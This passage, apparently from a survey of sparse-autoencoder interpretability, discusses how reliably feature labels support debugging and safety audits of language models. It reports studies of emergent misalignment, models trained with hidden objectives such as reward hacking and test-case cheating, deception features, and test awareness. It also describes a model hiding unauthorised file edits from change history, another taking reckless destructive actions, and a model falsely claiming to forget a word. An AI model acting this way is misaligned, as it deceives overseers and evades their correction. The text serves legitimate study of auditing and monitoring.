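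1. Label every live feature once from its top examples. For 12 million features, this costs about $2,400 with gpt-4o-mini.
2. Screen the features for relevance, both by searching the labels and by scoring the features on prompts that show the behaviour in question.
3. Test the labels of the remaining features on new texts. Labelling and scoring 5,000 features again with better models costs about $118, and testing 500 of them over their whole activation range costs about $100.
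4. Study the few features that matter most by hand, with ablation, steering and, if necessary, an analysis of their circuits.

The second stage needs both kinds of search because the first stage mislabels some features. Searching the labels for French would have missed the feature labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but searching for features active on French prompts could have found it.

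A random sample of the features that the screening rejected is also worth testing. If none of 300 sampled features is relevant, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejected features are. In a dictionary of 12 million features, though, that could still leave up to about 120,000 relevant ones.

The first three stages cost less than $2,700 in model fees and also need some computing time for the activations and relevance scores. If the last stage takes a day for each of ten features, a researcher's wages will probably exceed all the other costs combined. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare their system with an earlier manual analysis that took about a day and identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks in Python code. Their system found two of the four in under two minutes. However, the model had unusually few connections, and finding the neurons is only part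 of explaining how they work together.

Automated analyses still take work to set up. InterpAgent's search needs groups of prompts that someone has labelled, and PIE needs a suitable alteration for each prompt. Jedryszek and Crook had to work out by hand what each of Claude's descriptions predicted before they could check it against protein databases. Circuits take even more work, and Boggust and colleagues note that recent studies still relied on skilled people to relabel features according to their role in the network. Someone also has to test the automated judge on features whose meaning is already known, which is how Jedryszek and Crook discovered that 16 tokens were too few.

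## How much must be known about a feature to debug a model?

Debugging starts with a fault that someone has noticed, such as a classifier putting a news story in the wrong category. The debugger must find which features contribute to the fault, then change the model to fix it. Finding a feature that might be responsible takes much less knowledge than fixing the model.

Suppose a classifier files a story about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise under "space" because of a feature labeled "Space Shuttle", which also responds to the word "enterprise". The label is incomplete, but it still leads the debugger to the right feature. A wrong label would do little harm at this stage, because the debugger would ablate the wrong feature, see that the story stayed under "space" and try another.

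The repair is riskier, because ablation removes everything a feature does, including whatever its label leaves out. Ablating the "Space Shuttle" feature might correct the carrier story's category but also make the model misclassify stories that really are about the shuttle. To avoid that, the person debugging the model has to know how the feature affects its output, including the feature's effect on concepts that often occur with the labelled one.

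### A classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) repaired a classifier using very simple judgments about its features. The classifier uses the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a short biography to predict whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could get the right answer by detecting gender instead of profession.

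On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time. Its answer matched the person's gender (professor for a man, nurse for a woman) 87.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a classifier that ignored gender. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but less than 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses.

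The repair method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much ablating each SAE feature would change the classifier's performance on its training data, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person decide whether each of these features is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original, biased data.

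| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers made a yes-or-no judgment about whether each feature should influence a decision about someone's profession. They looked at the texts that activated the feature most strongly and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. A feature that responds to women's names and one that promotes the word "she" deserve different labels, but neither should influence the decision. The researchers therefore did not need to choose an exact label, explain the weak activations or measure sensitivity. Kim and colleagues' experts took 50 seconds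 per item in a different labelling task, and at that rate 67 judgments would take less than an hour.

These quick judgments were accurate enough to match the result of choosing features with gender labels. Marks and colleagues used the labels in the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender, and ablating those also gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%. The method did need units that a person could understand. The researchers abandoned a version with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them, and even ablating the 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

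Simple judgments were enough partly because the first step had already selected features by their estimated effect on the classifier, so the person only had to decide whether that effect was legitimate. The balanced set then tested the whole repair, so a serious mistake would have shown up as low accuracy or continued reliance on gender.

### Persona features

OpenAI used a similar approach on a fault with a less obvious cause. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user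 who needed money quickly.

They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features, and narrowed these down by their effects:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at a fixed strength, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.
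3. For the features that caused the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten strongest.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction and confirmed that this reduced their misalignment.

The researchers focused on what the ten features meant only after the features had passed all of these tests. To label the features, they read top examples from web pages and chats, had OpenAI's o3 model suggest labels, and listed the vocabulary tokens that each feature's direction promotes most.

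They called the most influential feature "toxic persona". On web pages it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. The tokens with the highest activations often aren't obviously toxic, so it would be hard to score the label token by token, but the diagnosis didn't depend on such a score. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

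The labels did help explain the behavior. GPT-4o may have learned many kinds of character from its original training data, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more likely, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model then takes on the character's other habits. Some evidence for this account comes from outside the SAE. When Wang's team rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned alternative personas such as "AntiGPT".

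*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the GPT-4o findings to four open-weight models by making the same kind of comparison. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to their normal rates. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Such a search can help a debugger find the source of a fault in the training data, which labels and steering alone don't reveal.

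Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had a model that could grade it. They could also compare versions of the model from before and after a short, narrow round of training, so the features they were looking for were likely to stand out. Someone who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison.

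### Does what activates a feature predict what it does?

In both cases the researchers measured or estimated the features' effects before relying on their labels. Using the labels alone would take less work, but recent experiments indicate that it isn't safe to assume a feature's effects will match its label. Sometimes they do match. Steering with the code-error feature, for example, produced error messages, as its label would suggest.

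Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied scores that rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour. Like labels from top examples, these scores depend on when a feature is active, not on what happens when someone changes it. In one example, the language model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest score for this kind of question barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

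An activation can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two activations are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. Running the model on ordinary text can't show which activation affects the output, because the two differ only when someone changes one of them. A similar problem can arise with SAE features that are often active together.

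Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how ablating a single feature would change the probability of the right answer. One used a probe, in this case a straight line fitted to the relationship between the feature's activation and that probability. The other used the model's gradients, which Chen and colleagues also used to select features. They tested both on four language models and tasks including factual recall and arithmetic. Depending on the model, the gradients correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for the probe.

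The probe's result looks worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong whenever the ablation had any effect. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens. Mostly for this reason, it almost entirely missed the effects of about a third of the selected features in three of the four models. A probe that read every position corrected most of these misses but still overestimated the features' effects.

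The difference also affects which feature a debugger would choose. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked whether each method gave its top rank to the feature that had the largest effect when steered. Gradients did so in 16 combinations and the discovery score in three. But gradients are reliable only for moderate changes. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, most gradient predictions were wrong by more than half of the predicted effect. The researchers still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidate features, and a rough label is acceptable at that stage of debugging.

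In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what activates a feature with the tokens that the feature promotes. They built an agent, a language model that runs its own experiments, to write an input label for what activates the feature and an output label for the tokens. To pass, an input label had to correctly predict activity on at least 80% of texts that fitted it and inactivity on at least 80% of near misses. An output label had to account for at least half of the total increase in token scores, after a penalty for any tokens that the feature actually suppresses.

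Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 passed both tests. In 70.7% of these, the two labels had different meanings:

| Relation between the labels | Share of features | Example of what activates a feature | Tokens that the same feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
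| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Input labels are still useful in some of these seven in ten cases, because many of the connected pairs are close. For example, one feature responds to trucks and promotes words like "freight" and "loading". A language model sorted the pairs and the researchers reviewed its decisions, but the line between two meanings isn't always clear. Some of the connections would surprise anyone who had seen only the input label. One feature responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", so amplifying it to make a model write about solitude would probably produce much nastier text.

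Labeling both ends of a feature also helped with choosing features for steering. The researchers started with 500 concept-feature pairs and used the two labels to filter out features that seemed unsuitable. On a measure that combines steering quality with the number of pairs kept, filtering scored 23.2% higher than not filtering. The full analysis takes about 760,000 tokens per feature, roughly 45 times as many as InterpAgent, so it is practical only for a short list of features.

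In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested whether well-fitting labels lead to good repairs. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". They tried to change one fact in the model's activations, such as the recipient's name, by removing one feature and adding another. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then gave the same answer as it did with the real activations from a sentence with the other recipient.

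In one version of the test, the researchers chose the features whose activity best matched a label such as "the recipient is Mary". In the other, they ignored labels and chose the swap that brought the activations closest to those from the other sentence. The better types of SAE could compete with directions computed from labelled examples, especially when the researchers chose features without labels. The method without labels had an advantage because it used the activations that the edit was supposed to produce. People debugging a model often have such a pair of inputs, one on which the model fails and a similar one on which it succeeds. However, these SAEs were trained on the same kind of sentences used in the test, and SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse.

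### Side effects on other concepts

A feature can have the intended effect and still disturb other behaviour. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured this with artificial sentences whose voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area they controlled. They trained SAEs on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

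The features looked well separated when judged by their activations alone. Most carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe kept helping substantially until it had at least ten.

Steering gave a different picture. For each concept, such as positive sentiment, Mueller and colleagues used gradients to find the feature that promoted it most. They set that feature to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They then calculated

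selectivity = |change in the intended concept| ÷ sum of |changes in unrelated concepts|

If steering shifts the intended concept by 3 and four unrelated concepts by 2, 2, 3 and 3, the selectivity is 3/10, or 0.3. The researchers tested 12 combinations of language model, SAE type and training data. In 11 of them, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the side effects together were three to four times as large as the intended effect. That total covers several concepts, and a single side effect was usually smaller than the intended effect. Some features had much higher selectivity than average, above 1 in a few cases.

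Poor separation of correlated concepts by the SAE can't fully explain the side effects. The researchers varied the correlation in the SAE's training data between pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, from weak (0.1) to very strong (0.9), and the side effects were widespread even when the correlation was weak. Some of them may come from the language models' own training on ordinary text, where sentiment and subject matter are often related.

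More encouragingly for debuggers, when the researchers steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. If this holds more widely, a debugger can measure each feature's side effects once and add them up, without testing every combination. The researchers call such features disjoint but not independent, because they don't interfere with each other but each still affects concepts it isn't supposed to.

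Ordinary repairs may not cause side effects of this size. Five times the maximum activation is a much stronger intervention than most ablations, and the artificial sentences varied in only four ways. The measurements also came from probes, not from text the models wrote. The experiment still shows that features whose activations look separate can have overlapping effects.

Persona features have their own side effects. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Both features raise the overall misalignment score, so someone who looked only at that score could easily miss the difference. None of the ten features alone reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model, which suggests that several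 features act together. Wang and colleagues think circuit analysis may be needed to explain how.

An edit can even succeed by overwriting almost all the information in an activation. Makelov's team gives the example of an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of the facts in a sentence. Swapping one feature for another would change the recipient's name as intended, but it would also replace all the other facts. Counting the edited features would not reveal this, so the researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

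### What to check before accepting a repair

Before accepting a repair, a debugger should test it on new examples of the fault, at the strength the repaired model will use. Those examples must separate the real cause from whatever usually accompanies it. SHIFT would have seemed harmful if tested only on biographies like those in the classifier's training data, because the ablation, before any further training, reduced accuracy on male professors and female nurses from about 99% to about 92%. On female professors and male nurses, it raised accuracy from less than 25% to more than 80%.

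Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a repair that needs no such counterexamples. They used none to make the repair, but they needed some to know that it had worked. Testing a repair usually requires fewer examples than training a new classifier. With 200 biographies of female professors, for instance, one could measure an accuracy of about 90% to within roughly four percentage points.

The debugger should also test behaviour unrelated to the fault. The feature's effects on output are a better guide to what to test than its label. If a feature responds to tourism and promotes place names, the debugger should check questions about geography as well as holidays. Broader tests are also necessary, because nobody can list every side effect in advance. Which side effects are acceptable depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues tolerated up to 10% incoherent answers to find out which features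 mattered, but few people would want to use a model that gave so many.

A simpler fix, retraining the model on correct data, may work just as well and requires no knowledge of persona features. Wang's team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which the researchers attribute to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

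The simple fix needs the same checks as any other. On a wider set of tests, all the misbehaviours became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Training on health advice removed most of the malicious answers, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code. A debugger who tested only for malicious answers would have missed this remaining part of the original problem.

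Training the profession classifier on balanced data was simpler than the full SHIFT procedure, gave almost the same overall accuracy, and did slightly better on the worst group. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues found that probes trained on labelled examples identified known concepts much better than SAE features did, and they recommend such methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

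Features are more useful when the debugger doesn't know what is wrong or has no data to correct it. They can also help monitor a repair. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. If the feature stays unusually active after a repair, the debugger has reason to keep looking, but low activity doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

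## How much must be known to audit a model for safety?

A debugger starts with a known fault, but an auditor has to find out whether there is one. The auditor may suspect that a model deceives its users, for example, and may also be asked to confirm that it doesn't. How much the auditor must know about a feature depends on how the audit uses it:

- A feature used as a lead suggests what to investigate. If a feature labelled "criticism of regulation" is active on unrelated prompts, the auditor can ask the model about regulation and judge its answers. A rough label is enough, because the conclusion rests on the answers.
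- A feature used as a detector raises an alarm whenever it is active. The auditor needs to have measured its specificity and sensitivity on realistic inputs.
- A feature used as evidence of absence supports a claim such as "the deception feature was silent, so the model was honest". The feature must have high sensitivity, and the auditor must also have covered every other feature that could carry the concept.

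A bad lead wastes some of the auditor's time, whereas false evidence of absence could put a dangerous model into use.

### Features as leads

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with various auditing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it.

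Marks, the study's first author, later wrote that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, also worked well for this task, although SAE-based methods had at first seemed the best. The audit is therefore weak evidence that features were necessary. The audit also didn't depend on precise feature labels, because the researchers could check each team's answer against the objective they had trained into the model.

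Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety, and not to admit it. An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

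The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the audited model and collected the 50 most active features on each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. On average, the tool helped the agent very little. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another language model write varied texts for the audited model to continue, and it did not use the audited model's internals.

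The researchers single out one case in which SAEs did better. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of these models, the agent discovered the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs. The SAE tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. The labels only had to suggest the subject. Two of the tools that did not use the model's internals did even better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

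A good label doesn't help an investigator who doesn't know what to do with it. Other models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One feature found in these models was directly relevant because it concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator would probably have helped more than a deeper interpretation of the feature.

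### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, manipulation and secrecy. They warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a scam, so an active "deception" feature may reflect only what the text is about.

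When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions about itself, features related to destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts became active. They caution that this doesn't imply the model has malicious goals. For instance, a feature for harmful AI might become active when the model explains that it was trained to be harmless.

Steering doesn't resolve the ambiguity. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum activation, the model planned to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can cause deception, but not that it is active when the model deceives someone without steering.

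To separate the two interpretations, one would need situations in which they predict different activations:

| Situation | If the feature represents the subject of lying | If the feature represents the model's own lying |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a story about a liar | Active | Inactive |
| The model lies about its work, and the text doesn't mention lying | Inactive | Active |
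| The model makes an honest mistake | Inactive | Inactive |

For the second situation, the tester has to know that the model is lying rather than mistaken. The tester can, for example, ask the same question with and without an incentive to lie, and keep only the cases in which the model answers correctly without the incentive. If the feature is active in both of the first two situations, it may represent lying in general, and an auditor who uses it as an alarm would also have to check who is lying. Ablation can then show whether the feature contributes to the model's lies.

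Templeton and colleagues asked a model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. Just before this answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they held the feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. An auditor watching only features labelled "deception" could have missed this one.

### Features as detectors

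Serious misbehaviour should be rare, so a detector for it has the same problem with false alarms as a label for a rarely active feature. If a model deceives its user in one of every 10,000 conversations, and a feature is active in 95% of the deceptive conversations and 1% of the honest ones, reviewers would have to read about 106 flagged conversations for each deception they found.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with linear probes as detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers trained the detectors on activations from Gemma 2 9B for 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as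 a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or that the SAE may have failed to learn it. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did much worse on new prompts than probes trained on the activations themselves, so at least part of the problem seems to be that the SAE lost some relevant information.

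In the same project, features did help the researchers find flaws in the training data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before comparing the detectors. This may have helped the probe, which could otherwise have learned to detect brackets. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could identify such flaws about as well.

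Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. Marks objected that the comparison was weak evidence about the quality of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector than a probe. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person use the labels to decide which features the detector may rely on, as in the SHIFT repair of the profession classifier.

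Probes also need labelled examples of exactly what they should detect. Harmful prompts are easy to collect. It is harder to collect examples that show whether a model is trying to give the correct answer or the answer people believe is correct, because the two are usually the same. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable in cases like this. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating the data as into interpretability. When suitable data exist, the DeepMind results favour a probe.

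### Features in Anthropic's system cards

AI developers publish system cards with new models to report the models' capabilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes a detailed audit based on features. The model had behaved well in all 100 scenarios of a test designed to tempt it into misconduct, but more than 80% of the time it had said that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

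Anthropic compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training and looked for the features whose average activation on such scenarios had increased most. A language model wrote most of the labels, but people relabelled the features of particular interest. The researchers picked out four features, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

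Choosing these four features took some judgement. Only two of them were among the ten features that had increased most on the 100 scenarios. The other eight of those ten included features for JavaScript code and for colons in a data format.

The researchers then suppressed these four features and six others by steering the model away from each feature's direction. They did the same with four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. In every case, the model was less likely to mention being tested. In some cases it also misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features reduced these mentions by a smaller amount and caused no misconduct, so the misconduct was not simply the result of disturbing the model.

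The same features would have made poor detectors of misaligned responses. The researchers tested them on 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features only weakly predicted which were misaligned. Suppressing the features could change the model's behaviour, but they explained only a small part of the variation in that behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests had become more prominent during training and influenced some of its behaviour, and it called for more realistic tests. This conclusion does not require an exact label or high sensitivity, because it rests mainly on the suppression experiments.

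The system card also stresses that the model never behaved worse in these experiments than its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. But suppressing one feature may leave the model with other ways to recognise a test, so the experiments don't show how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test at all.

By April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it was monitoring internal activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. *Section 4b*, from a set of notes on the card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts and used features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, says Anthropic used gradients to find which features affected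 the model's behaviour.

The Mythos Preview card also reports a few attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In one, an early version of the model found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the files' change history. The newsletter writer kenhuangus quotes the card as saying that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the model's reasoning. The cover-up was already visible in the model's actions, but the active features make an innocent explanation less likely.

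Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 relies more heavily on the model's internals. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Features are better evidence of what a model knows than of what it intends, but this claim has the same problem as the deception feature. A "transgression" feature might be active only because the transcript mentions a rule. The evidence would be stronger if the feature were much more active when the model broke the rule than when it obeyed the rule in the same situation.

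The model's ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to measure how well a detector works. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A feature's sensitivity in staged scenarios may therefore differ from its sensitivity in real conversations.

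### When the model doesn't explain itself

Auditors look inside a model partly because its own explanations may be incomplete or false. If they are accurate, asking the model may work just as well, and a tool that appears to read its internals may only be helping the auditor ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate these possibilities.

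Researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten fields. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on whether logging is off and how closely people are supervising it. They trained some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation that named entirely different fields, and some without any explanations.

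An auditor, played by GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool. It proposed a rule, which GPT-4.1 used to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The SAE tool gave the auditor automated labels for the features that gradients had identified as most relevant. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| What the auditor saw in addition to the ten decisions | No training to explain | True explanations | False explanations |
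|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features and their labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Relevance of each field, from a gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

SAE features gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions. The best gradient method improved predictions by four to six percentage points. It helped most when the auditor had to identify which fields the rule used, raising the score on that task by 16.8 points for models without training in explanations.

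Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the tools' scores distinguished the fields a rule used from those it did not. The SAE scores did no better than chance. A feature for a car's colour can show that the model represents the colour, but not that the colour affects its decision.

The researchers also derived a limit on how much a tool can help. The greatest possible improvement in accuracy is at most

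√(½ × I)

where I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples, the explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02 (measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no internal tool can improve the predictions.

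Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder than their test, because its rules are simple and its fields are clearly labelled. But the test may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. It used public SAEs made for the original Gemma models, and these SAEs might lack features for rules that the models learned later. An auditor who trained a new SAE on the altered model might do better, but would need more compute.

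### Describing a whole activation in words

Some newer methods describe a model's whole activation at a token in ordinary language, without dividing it into features. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *AuditBench*, oracles were among the best tools for looking inside the models. They improved on chat alone for eight of the 14 hidden behaviours. For the behaviour involving AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, compared with eight with SAEs.

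The oracle's raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use directly, so the researchers queried the oracle five times per token and filtered the results in several stages. The benefits also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. When the models had been trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did about four percentage points worse with the tools for looking inside the model, taken together, than with chat alone.

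Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates an activation into a paragraph of English and then back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the first, the paragraph presumably contains much of the same information. The method indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. It also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages. There the description was only a lead, since the researchers could examine the data themselves.

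An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true. The part of the system that turns text back into an activation might ignore a false detail, or the two parts might come to use a phrase in a sense human readers wouldn't recognise. The descriptions are also harder to test than feature labels. A label applies to every text that activates the feature, so a tester can collect counterexamples, whereas each description is about a single activation.

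Measuring these errors is difficult even for a simple claim. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. Every SWE-bench problem is a test, so the method would miss 74% of them if used to detect tests. But the descriptions might all be correct if Claude recognised only 26% of the problems as tests. Finding the error rate would require another way of knowing what Claude had recognised.

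### What a silent feature can show

To treat a feature's silence as evidence of absence, an auditor first has to establish how often the feature misses the behaviour. If it misses a proportion m of cases, the probability that it misses none of n independent cases is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, the probability of no misses in 299 cases is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who tests about 300 cases and finds no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Smaller tests support much weaker claims:

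| Cases tested without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% claim to 473. The calculation also applies to behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in 100 scenarios, which means only that it would probably misbehave in less than 3% of similar ones.

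The cases must be examples of the behaviour itself. To measure how often a deception feature misses deception, the auditor needs 300 cases in which the model was deceptive, rather than texts about deception. The cases must also be reasonably independent, since 300 rewordings of the same ten lies might provide little more evidence than ten cases.

Few auditors will have 300 natural examples of deception, so they may have to train a model to deceive or stage situations that encourage it. The result applies only to deception of that kind. *AuditBench* gives some idea of how much the training method can matter. Its tools had an average success rate of 51.3% on models trained with one combination of methods and 22.2% on models trained with another, although the hidden behaviours were the same. A feature that detects every lie in a model trained on examples of lying might miss lies by a model that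 learned to lie in another way.

The miss rate of a deception feature determines how much an auditor should infer when the feature is inactive. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and the feature is never active on honest answers. If the feature misses half of all deceptive answers, finding it inactive lowers the probability of deception only to 5.3%. If it misses 1% of them, the probability falls to 0.1%.

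The auditor also has to consider features that nobody is monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at least ten features that seemed relevant to recognising a test, with labels as varied as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". Someone who monitored only the feature for fake or suspicious content could not have ruled out that the model recognised a test just because that feature was inactive. Absorption makes this worse, because a more specific feature may activate in place of the general one being monitored.

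Monitoring every feature in the SAE would not be enough either, because the SAE may miss many of the model's features. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features, but they thought it quite likely that they had found too few by orders of magnitude. They also examined only the model's middle layer. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did.

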